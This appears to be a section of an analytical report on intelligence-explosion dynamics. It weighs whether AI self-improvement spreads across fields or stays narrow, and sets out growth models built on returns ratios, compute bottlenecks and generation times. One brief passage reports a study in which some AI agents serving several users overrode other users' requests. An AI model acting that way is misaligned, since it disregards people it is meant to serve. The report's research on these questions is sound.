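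One suggestion from Epoch AI is to find an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for, and see whether it correlates with the main dimension. It is hard to know what counts as unusual, because outsiders don't know what was in the training data. A more direct test is to change one ability and measure the others:

1. Make several copies of one model and leave one of them unchanged.
2. Train each of the other copies in a single field, using the same amount of compute.
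3. Test every copy in every field on new questions, including fields in which none of them had extra training.
4. Repeat the experiment with other starting models, to make sure the result is not peculiar to one.

Suppose the gains over the unchanged copy, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Extra training in | Gain in mathematics | Gain in coding | Gain in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20 | 8 | 1 |
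| Coding | 9 | 18 | 1 |
| Law | 1 | 0 | 15 |

Training in mathematics would then raise coding scores by 8 points, or 44% of the 18 points gained from direct training in coding, but would raise law scores by only 1 point, or 7% of the 15 gained from direct training in law. A leaderboard could still show a strong general factor. If some companies trained their models in all three fields and others in none, the first group's models would score higher in every field, so mathematics and law scores would be correlated across models.

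To test this in self-improving systems, researchers could run a self-improvement loop for many rounds, accepting changes based only on a test of AI research ability. They would also record the system's scores in medicine, law and other fields, without feeding those scores back into the loop. If those scores kept rising too, selecting only for AI research ability could move a system up the main dimension. If they stayed flat, the loop's success would weaken the correlations between fields that today's leaderboards show.

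## Whether improvements spread across domains

If self-improving AI produces a series of specialised systems, the medicine and law scores in that experiment should stay flat. Some people expect even a very fast intelligence explosion to produce thousands of narrow systems, because these cost less and do their jobs better. Others expect broad systems to outcompete narrow ones, because much of what a system learns in one field helps it in others.

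### Drexler's services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, gave the most detailed account of an intelligence explosion without a central mind. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes *comprehensive AI services*, a growing collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft. The collection includes a service that develops new services.

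Drexler accepts that AI will improve itself. As AI advances, people can automate more human tasks, including the parts of AI research they still do themselves, so AI will eventually speed up all of AI research. This doesn't require any program to rewrite itself. One system might search for better architectures while another tests the results, so that the process as a whole improves AI. Drexler considers this a more direct path to an intelligence explosion than a self-modifying agent, which would need the same abilities in one program.

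He also doubts that anyone would gain much from building such an agent. Customers want a system that can drive a car, prove a theorem or care for a patient, and none of these jobs requires every ability an AI could have. Separate services are also easier to manage. Developers can test a translation system by itself, compare it with a rival's, and keep a stable version running while they work on the next one.

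Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space, and each service as a tile covering part of it, to show how narrow systems could add up to general ability. A request goes to the nearest tile. If it falls into a gap, a development service trains a new specialist, which is slow the first time but adds a tile for later requests. If that fails, a broader and slower research service looks for a new way to train one.

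If a clinic has 5,000 scans of an unusual kind with confirmed diagnoses, a development service might adapt an existing X-ray reader to them in a day. If only forty such scans exist, the service has much less to work with, however good it is at building specialised systems.

Drexler counts a full set of AI services as general intelligence. How general the set appears depends on how quickly it gains the services it lacks, as with Chalmers's indirect route to a general explosion.

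Drexler did not foresee how strong and general language models might be, as he admits in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025). About a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model, he wrote that it would be surprising if one network architecture were best at proposing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French. GPT-2's successors can translate, write code and answer medical questions with a single set of weights. Drexler's claim was only about which architecture is *best* at each task, but people may still use a general model that is second best at most of them.

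### Hanson on content and architecture

Robin Hanson, who wrote the betterness parody, has another reason to expect gains to stay narrow. He thinks a mind's overall design, or architecture, contributes little to its ability, and most of the ability comes from a huge stock of accumulated detail. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the passage where Hanson argues this.

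Hanson wrote that in sixty years of research, high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to how well AI systems performed. He compared brains to cities and economies, which depend less on a clever plan than on having many capable parts. He thought that human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates, and that humans got ahead mainly by sharing culture.

If Hanson is right, an AI can't become a good lawyer just by redesigning itself. It would also need to know thousands of cases, what judges tend to accept, and which contract clauses cause trouble ten years later. Very little of this would help it with chemistry, so it would improve one field at a time.

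The passage makes fifteen claims in a short space, and Muehlhauser agreed with a reader that the works it cites support them much less strongly than Hanson suggests. Language models have since provided a better test, and Hanson looks about half right. Content mattered a great deal. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites two analysts who attribute most of the improvement in models' performance per unit of compute to better data, not better algorithms. But a single training run could cover law, chemistry and cookery together, because people had already written so much about all three. Hanson's argument still applies to knowledge that nobody has written down.

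### The argument from limited resources

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers should stop aiming for generality. Its four authors include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. They first argue that human intelligence isn't general either. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but computer programs beat him easily. In their view, he is good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess.

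Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of any of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. That is true, but a machine that could handle only those same tasks could still do every job that people do.

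Their technical argument is more relevant to self-improvement. During training, two tasks may require opposite changes to the same weight. Suppose translation would improve if a weight rose by 0.3, and chess would improve if it fell by 0.2. Training on both raises it by 0.1, which is too little for translation and the wrong direction for chess. Researchers call the resulting loss of performance *negative transfer*.

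Many large models reduce this problem through *routing*, which sends each input to a few specialised groups of weights and leaves the others idle. Goldfeder and colleagues see routing as evidence that even apparently general models work best by specialising internally. They also point to AlphaFold's success at predicting protein structures. They doubt that a system that also folded laundry could match AlphaFold unless it had specialised parts.

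That exception weakens their argument as a case for a series of separate systems. If the protein specialist and the laundry specialist belong to one model, a single developer owns both, and improving the components they share can help with both jobs. The finite-resources version of the no-free-lunch theorem that Goldfeder and colleagues use doesn't rule this out. They point out that energy divided among infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each one, but the number of useful tasks is finite, and many of them overlap.

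The goal they propose is also fairly general. A "superhuman adaptable intelligence" could learn to outdo people at anything they can do, and to do useful tasks that they can't. Its measure of success is how quickly it learns something new. Calling a very fast learner specialised would make little practical difference.

### When a specialist is worth building

The compute needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of weights multiplied by the amount of text it trains on. Developers usually increase both together, so a model ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much compute to train. *Orchestrating Intelligence* uses this relationship to compare three ways to spend the same training budget: one model with 500 billion weights, 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 models with 5 billion each. The 100 models have ten times as many weights in total as the single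 large model, and each takes less compute to run.

This comparison leaves out the abilities that all the models need. A cardiology model and a tax model, for example, both have to process English and do arithmetic. Suppose training these shared abilities takes 90 units of compute and each speciality takes 1 more. Training 100 specialists separately from scratch would take 9,100 units, whereas training one general model and adapting it 100 times would take 190. Under the second plan, a developer would use 90 units before it had any specialist, and could then add each field with 1 more.

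Drexler acknowledges that fine-tuning an existing model avoids some of the cost of specialisation. He also expects the non-computing costs to fall. Few people now know both cardiology and how to train a model, but an AI assistant could guide cardiologists through the training.

Running costs give developers another reason to specialise. Suppose translating 1,000 pages costs $10 with a general model and $1 with a small translation model, and the small model costs $900,000 to build. The small model pays for itself after 100 million pages. A software company with manuals in forty languages might translate that many, but a museum that translates its labels once a year never will. Developers therefore tend to build specialists for common tasks and use the general model for rare ones.

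People also specialise because learning takes up so much of their lives. A surgeon who trained for fifteen years can't copy that skill into a lawyer, but a developer can copy a model's weights in minutes, and so only has to pay to train each skill once. One of the main reasons people specialise therefore doesn't apply to AI, though copying doesn't make a large model any cheaper to run.

### Why breadth can help with a narrow job

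The case for general systems rests partly on *shared representations*, internal patterns that a model develops for one task and can use for others. Translation, one of Drexler's favourite examples of a narrow service, draws on broad learning. A translator who knows what valves do is more likely to translate a sentence about a leaking valve correctly. Drexler himself suggests that knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering could all improve a translator.

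A second argument draws on the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 observation that methods that make good use of growing compute tend to beat those that rely on human knowledge of a field. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this but distinguish knowing about a field from focusing on it. Engineers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a good protein model, but they can still gain by training it only on proteins.

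General models have commercial advantages too. One product can check a customer's contracts and repair their spreadsheets, and the company has only one model to maintain. When the company improves that model, customers in every field get the new version at the same time, although it may not do all of their work better.

### General models against specialists

In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared a specialised system with a general-purpose one. The specialised system, o1-ioi, was built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, and used hand-designed strategies for generating solutions and choosing which ones to submit. It finished in the 49th percentile under the contest's rules and reached the gold-medal standard only under more relaxed rules. A later general-purpose model, o3, reached the gold-medal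 standard under the normal rules without those strategies.

The comparison was uneven because o3 was a newer and stronger model. The strategies did help the older model, so specialisation worked for a while. But anyone who spends a year building a specialised system risks having the next general model outperform it, which discourages investment in such systems wherever general models are improving quickly.

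Protein design is a harder test because specialised models dominated the field. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed signs of binding to all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the general models worked alongside them rather than replacing them.

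The clearest sign that a skill can spread across domains came when Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model kept 48 of a possible 57.5 points of improvement, or about 83%, without the material most directly about hacking.

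The likely explanation is that hacking requires much the same skills as writing and debugging software. Some attack material may also have stayed in the training data, since filters miss things. Either way, hacking is close to programming, so the result is much weaker evidence about whether programming helps with nursing or diplomacy.

Huan, Li and colleagues came closer to a controlled experiment in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They trained versions of one model on mathematics alone and tested them on other kinds of work. Versions trained by reinforcement learning generalised well, while versions trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some general ability. The researchers also examined more than twenty existing models and found that, in most of those that were good at mathematics, the gains had not spread to other fields. Whether a gain spreads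 therefore depends on how developers train the model as well as on the subject. Most of the other tests also had clear answers, so the experiment could not show whether gains spread to work that is hard to mark.

### The unevenness that remains

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). A growing gap means that gains on checkable tasks become much smaller when they spread to open-ended ones, though some improvement can still spread. If a model's score rose from 40 to 90 on checkable tasks and from 30 to 45 on open-ended ones, the gap would grow from 10 points to 45 even though the model had improved at both.

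Reed argues that the gap exists because AI models get good at what they have a chance to practise. He notes that models could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam when they were still far from able to work as lawyers. The way companies teach models new skills seems to support him. Mechanize, which builds training environments, describes one engineer spending a week on an environment that fixes one weakness observed in a leading model. Reed says nobody would need to do this work piece by piece if skill in one field spread easily to others.

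He thinks the missing ingredient is a record of people doing the work. The code that programmers put online is such a record, but negotiators leave memoirs. A model that has read every book about negotiation has learned to write convincingly about it, but not necessarily to negotiate. Many tasks leave no record of their steps at all, so even a model that needed a thousand times less data would have nothing to learn them from.

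One reply is that AI researchers could simulate the missing practice. Reed objects that an AI in a data centre can't tell whether its simulated election campaigns resemble real ones without access to some real ones. Reed also argues that in markets, the relevant facts may not exist yet, because customers often find out what they want only when somebody offers it to them.

People who expect a fast general explosion have a better reply, which Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* sets out. In their account, AI would first automate coding and AI research, where results are easy to check, and then use that ability to invent a learning algorithm as efficient as a human's. It could then learn most other fields from simulated practice and a little real experience, much as a new doctor learns without seeing a million patients.

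The two sides disagree mainly about whether improvements in one domain spread to others. Reed doubts that researchers could develop a general learning algorithm inside a data centre, because they would need a wide variety of real problems to tell which algorithm learns best.

Reed is probably right that an AI in an isolated data centre would learn little about negotiation. His suggestion that learning efficiency can't be tested without the rest of the economy is less convincing, because researchers can make up unfamiliar games and measure how quickly a system works out the rules, as in the benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Those games would not teach a system how voters think, but they could help it learn this faster once it interacted with voters.

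The blogger and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about transfer from mathematics to AI research. In a quote in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he says he thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is already good at, where enormous persistence turns up many results that people had missed. If so, gains in mathematics would carry over to the field that drives the self-improvement loop. That would make an intelligence explosion more likely, but it would not make the explosion any broader.

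The evidence so far falls between the two extreme predictions. General models have taken over work that people once expected separate systems to do, and skills spread readily between neighbouring fields such as programming and hacking. But a self-improvement loop that targeted only AI research would probably improve AI's performance in law and medicine much less, and further gains in those fields would require data about how people do the work.

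### Specialists that act as one system

A collection of specialists might still behave like one general system. *Orchestrating Intelligence* gives the example of Biomni, a Stanford research group's system in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Drexler now describes generality as a speciality of its own, in which a large model interprets the request, divides up the work and passes the pieces to other systems.

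Genewein and colleagues treat large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. They describe superintelligence as a system more capable than a large organisation of people, and such organisations are made up mostly of specialists.

Agents in a collective can specialise without different training. OpenAI used around 10,000 agents at once in the 88-hour run that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages, and that the agents work out how to organise themselves. An agent that spends three days on one lemma and keeps its notes becomes a specialist in that lemma, even if it started with the same weights as the others.

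The writer Ramez Naam doubts that adding agents makes AI much more capable. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that large teams mostly solve problems faster, and that the gains from adding agents diminish quickly on harder problems. In his example, if output grows as the number of agents raised to the power of 0.5, doubling output takes 4 times as many agents, but with a power of 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. He thinks the best evidence on large teams points to returns that are logarithmic or worse, though he says there is less data than he would like. OpenAI may have needed fewer agents for Navier–Stokes than it ran.

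*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) reports larger benefits. The researchers gave copies of a model a shared folder for exchanging notes, with no assigned roles, and compared them with copies working alone. On ARC-AGI-3, a team solved as many tasks as about four times that number of independent agents, and the advantage grew with team size. The benefit went beyond speed, because teams could reliably solve some tasks that no single agent could. In another test, four agents compressed a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 bytes for the best human solution.

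Even so, the team of 33 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved only 8.0% of the ARC-AGI-3 tasks, compared with 4.6% for 33 such agents working separately. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the benchmark's standard setup by November. The tasks and conditions may have differed, but using a better model seems to have helped far more than having agents work together.

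Park and colleagues also found that independent agents could do better than teams when compute was scarce or there was no clear measure of progress. Without such a measure, a team may not be able to tell which of 33 ideas is the good one, and sharing all of them may just spread the bad ones. Teams are therefore biased towards checkable work, as is the training of individual models.

*Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) reports less encouraging results. It compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent on ten benchmarks, using the same tools. At most one of the six did better on average, and the other five scored 2.6 to 11.3 points lower and cost more relative to their accuracy. Newer models might do better, because the experiment used GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, well before it began to describe this kind of teamwork.

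Groups can also behave in ways that tests of their members would not reveal. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes a study in which pairs of agents repeatedly chose a word and were rewarded when they picked the same one. Some populations settled on a word that their members had disfavoured when asked individually. Larger groups were more predictable, but the size at which the outcome became almost certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand. Drexler's plan to test each service separately would miss such effects.

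Whom the agents work for also matters. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated four settings in which several users shared something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents overrode other users' requests, and some teams stalled as they grew. Choosing a leader and stating priorities clearly helped when the agents shared a budget. A hospital where each department used its own agent to book a shared operating theatre would face much the same problem, even if every agent was excellent at its department's work.

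## How improvements compound over time

Either a team of specialised systems or one general model could run a self-improvement loop. In both cases, each improvement makes the system better at research but also uses up one of the easier discoveries. Progress speeds up if research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems, and slows down if it doesn't. Thorstad and the defenders of an explosion disagreed about this without putting numbers on it, but economists have an equation for doing so.

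### The growth equation

Let A be some measure of AI capability, leaving aside the problem of choosing one. The simplest model of self-improvement is

dA/dt = kA^r

where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, k is a constant that sets the starting pace, and r is the *returns parameter*. If A doubles, the speed of progress is multiplied by 2^r.

When r is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. When r is between 0 and 1, the yearly gains get larger but shrink as a percentage of A. When r is exactly 1, A grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. When r is above 1, the percentage keeps rising and A passes every finite number by a certain date, which Ord calls singular growth.

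If A starts at 1 and r is not 1, the solution is

A(t) = (1 − (r − 1)kt)^(−1/(r − 1))

With r = 1.3 and k = 0.5 per year, the part in brackets is 1 − 0.15t. It reaches zero after about 6.7 years, at which point A becomes infinite. With r = 0.6 and the same k, the solution is (1 + 0.2t)^2.5, so A rises about 16-fold in ten years.

| Years | r = 0.6 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
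| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 12 | 102 |
| 6 | 7.2 | 20 | 2,154 |
| 10 | 16 | 148 | no finite value |

After one year, the fastest case is only 9% ahead of the slowest, so anyone whose measurements were off by 10% could not tell them apart.

With r = 1.3, A can become infinite so soon because each doubling takes less time than the last. The first takes 15 months and each later one takes 81% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take 6.7 years in total. With r = 0.6, each doubling takes 32% longer than the last. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The equation may still describe much of the rise before it reaches some limit.

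### Where r comes from

The economist Charles Jones published the research equation behind most recent models in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

In Jones's work, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive they are. The other two symbols stand for two kinds of diminishing returns:

- λ (lambda) is at most 1 and measures how much researchers get in one another's way by duplicating work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 62%.
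- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers' percentage growth rate falls by 29% each time technology doubles.

With a fixed number of researchers and a positive β, growth is always slower than exponential. Jones attributed steady growth in the real economy to a rising population, which kept increasing the number of researchers.

AI could supply the extra researchers itself. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed amount of compute, C. The amount of research labour is then L = CA, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

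dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

so r = 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, which means that the doubled workforce, after allowing for duplication, more than makes up for the harder problems. For example, λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5 give the r of 1.3 in the table, while λ = 0.5 and β = 0.9 give 0.6.

### Estimates of the returns

λ and β are difficult to measure separately, so *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses their ratio, λ/β. The paper also calls this r, but this report calls it the "returns ratio" because its values differ from those of the returns parameter. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the returns ratio is 2 and the returns parameter is 1.3. One is above 1 exactly when the other is.

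The returns ratio is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research ever done on it. Researchers can estimate it from past growth. If efficiency doubles every 9 months and cumulative research doubles every 12.6 months, the ratio is 12.6 ÷ 9, or 1.4. That is the central estimate for image recognition, where Epoch AI used the number of people publishing papers as its measure of research. Eth and Davidson report these central estimates from Epoch AI's work:

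| Kind of software | Returns ratio |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of training data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles with true-or-false variables | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning with limited resources | 1.1 |

The estimates are very uncertain. For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raise their overall guess to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more compute every year, and an explosion driven only by software would not.

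Even with a ratio below 1, software could improve dramatically within a year. In Eth and Davidson's example, AI has just taken over all AI research and software doubles in the first month. With a ratio of 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold within a year before progress becomes much slower. With a ratio of 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the whole series would fit into three months if nothing stopped it.

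Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume a ceiling on how good software can get. The returns ratio falls by a fixed amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling. Suppose the ratio starts at 1.2, their median, and the ceiling is ten billion times the starting level, or about 33 doublings away. The ratio then drops below 1 after between five and six doublings. Progress stops accelerating when software is about 46 times better than at the start, which is still a tiny fraction of the ceiling.

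Davidson and Houlden allow the starting ratio to range from 0.4 to 3.6 and assume that full automation immediately speeds up software progress, most likely about eightfold. Their simulations give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at recent rates would happen within one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years would. These figures depend heavily on guesswork about the ceiling, and Davidson and Houlden describe the exercise as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

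These models also assume that quantity can replace quality. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out the absurd implication that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks, some of which only humans can do. *Efficiency* is the amount of work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do, and *capability* is the share of tasks it can do.

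In this model, unlimited AI labour raises research output by at most about sixfold if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do 90% of them. These limits assume that extra work on one task can partly make up for too little work on another. Without that assumption, the limits would be twofold and tenfold, as under Amdahl's law. A lasting acceleration therefore needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and each has its own returns ratio.

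For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that AI software has improved about 2.5-fold a year while the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two on a logarithmic scale is 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52). For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and the lengths of METR's test tasks. In this estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs humans, and the resulting ratio is 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22).

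Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so it is not the probability of an explosion. A more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two ratios in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth, but in none of those in the slowest fifth.

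Tadepalli also lists Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimate for language models, a ratio of 1.89 with a range from 1.07 to 3.21. This is the only listed range entirely above 1. Language models are closer to today's leading systems than chess programs are, so this estimate deserves more weight, but it too comes from years when compute was growing quickly.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the self-improvement loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply three effects: how much research improves algorithms, how much better algorithms improve AI, and how much better AI improves research. Using rough values for the first two, they calculate that the loop would sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Reports from AI companies suggest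 about 9%, which is probably too high.

Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop as it is now, while Tadepalli's condition describes where it is heading as AI takes over more of the work, so the two are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect of each extra point has been growing, which means the loop could pass the threshold later.

### Whether more researchers can replace more experiments

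An AI company with a million automated researchers would soon have far more ideas than it could test. Each test uses compute, and the supply of chips can't grow as fast as the number of copies of a program. How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments.

Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another. Inputs are substitutes if it is above 1, like two brands of flour, and complements if it is below 1, like bakers and ovens. A bakery with one oven soon gains nothing from hiring more bakers.

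Suppose researchers and experiments are equally important at first, and the number of researchers rises a hundredfold while experiments stay the same. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, total research effort rises 30-fold. With an elasticity of 1, it rises tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it almost doubles, and no number of additional researchers could make it fully double.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) calculate in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if the elasticity is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that λ is larger than β. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They think it's implausible that ideas get easier to find, because a fixed staff of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

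Eth and Davidson give several reasons to expect that research labour can substitute for compute. Better researchers could catch mistakes before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, and learn more from each result. They could also extrapolate from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. More efficient software also reduces the compute needed for a given kind of experiment.

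But as companies train larger models, they may need larger experiments, because an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one. Past researchers may also have made easy discoveries each time they reached a new scale, and with fixed compute there would be no new scales to reach.

Whitfill and Wu tried to determine whether compute can substitute for staff by looking at spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over that period, so if the two are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee.

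Whitfill and Wu estimated that when staff became 1% more expensive relative to compute, AI companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee, an elasticity of 2.58. But when they counted experiments close to the size of the largest models, rather than raw compute, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The two estimates differ because the largest models grew so fast that a near-full-size experiment became more expensive even as compute became cheaper.

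The data can't show which estimate is right, partly because they include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. An error in that fraction wouldn't distort the estimates if the true fraction stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or at least asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as much of either.

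Training compute may be another bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality adds nothing once it exceeds compute. A company with 100 units of compute would double capability by raising quality from 50 to 100, but raising it further would not help until the company got more chips.

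Better AI brings in money that companies can spend on more chips to improve AI further. Most of these models leave out that loop because it is slower than improving software. The omission matters little over several months, but it may make the models underestimate growth over several years.

### Growth in steps

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if a system became slightly better at research every second. But a company has to finish training a model before that model can help build the next one. Eth and Davidson suggest that this would delay an explosion rather than prevent it, provided that each training run was shorter than the last. If the first run took two months and each later one took 75% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months.

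Ord focuses on this delay, the time for one trip round the self-improvement loop, which he calls the *generation time*. He shows that if it is fixed, growth can't reach infinity in a finite time, however large each improvement is.

Suppose each round of self-improvement takes six months and raises capability by the square of its current value. Starting from 2, capability rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and reaches 3,263,442 after two years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability stays finite because only a finite number of rounds happen by any date and each adds a finite amount. The matching continuous equation reaches infinity after three months, halfway through the first round.

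Growth can become infinite only if the rounds get shorter. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined that AIs had taken over the work of doubling computer speeds, while running on those same computers. If the first doubling took two years, the AIs would then think twice as fast and finish the next in one year, and the one after that in six months. The sum 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … never exceeds four years, so in this model computing speed becomes infinite by the end of the fourth year.

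If we add the condition that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory has to make the new chips, the first five doublings take nearly four years and make the computers 32 times faster. After that, their speed doubles every month, which is a 4,096-fold gain each year. This growth is still very fast, but it is exponential, so there is no date at which the speed becomes infinite.

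Ord proves a general theorem for growth in steps. Let Tₙ be the length of round n and Aₙ the capability after it. Growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

1. *The Zeno condition*: T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time, so that infinitely many rounds fit into it.
2. *The boundlessness condition*: Aₙ eventually passes every finite level.

Growth is singular only if the gains in capability add up without limit while the total length of the rounds stays finite. Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. If the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, so growth is not singular even if every round multiplies capability by an enormous factor. If round n takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, the rounds shrink only slightly faster, but all of them fit into about a century. Growth is then singular even if round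 n adds only 1/n to capability.

A shrinking doubling time is therefore not enough to show that growth will become singular. If capability rose by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, fitting the growth equation would give an r above 1 and a date when capability becomes infinite, even though each round of improvement might be taking as long as before. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can settle the question, because the answer depends on what happens at every later level of capability.

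He doubts that generation times can get close to zero. The fast loops, such as rewriting a harness, soon run out of improvements if nothing else changes, and the slowest can take decades. He therefore considers the following sequence plausible:

- *Phase 0*: human researchers drive exponential growth, at roughly a constant percentage each year.
- *Phase 1*: AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter, and growth is faster than exponential.
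- *Phase 2*: the rounds can't get any shorter, and growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate.
- *Phase 3*: capability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

Only Phase 1 resembles the explosive versions of the growth equation. But Ord warns that even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, society would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

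### When each field has its own r

Most of these models track efficiency, so they describe growth in the amount of AI labour but not in the number of fields the AI can work in. Tadepalli's model tracks the range of tasks AI can do, but only within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Their condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate depends only on the narrow ones. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, though it might lead to a discovery that helps in every field, such as a much more efficient way of learning.

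The returns could also differ between fields. Even among kinds of software, Epoch AI's central estimates of r range from 0.8 to 3.5. If r were 1.3 for mathematics and 0.6 for law, and progress in each field contributed only to further progress in that field, the first table would apply to both. After six years, ability in mathematics would have grown more than 2,000-fold and ability in law about sevenfold.

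Fields are not really this separate, because AI research can supply labour to all of them. In a simple extension, AI research has an r of 1.3 (λ = 0.8, β = 0.5), and its growing workforce can work on two other fields. Both also have a λ of 0.8, but ideas get harder to find much faster in them (β = 2). One field needs only thinking, while the other also needs an input that AI can't multiply, such as clinical trials, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between thinking and that input. Everything starts at 1, and k = 0.5.

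| Years | AI research | Field that needs only thinking | Field that also needs trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 102 | 6.1 | at most 3.1 |
| 6 | 2,154 | 14 | at most 3.4 |
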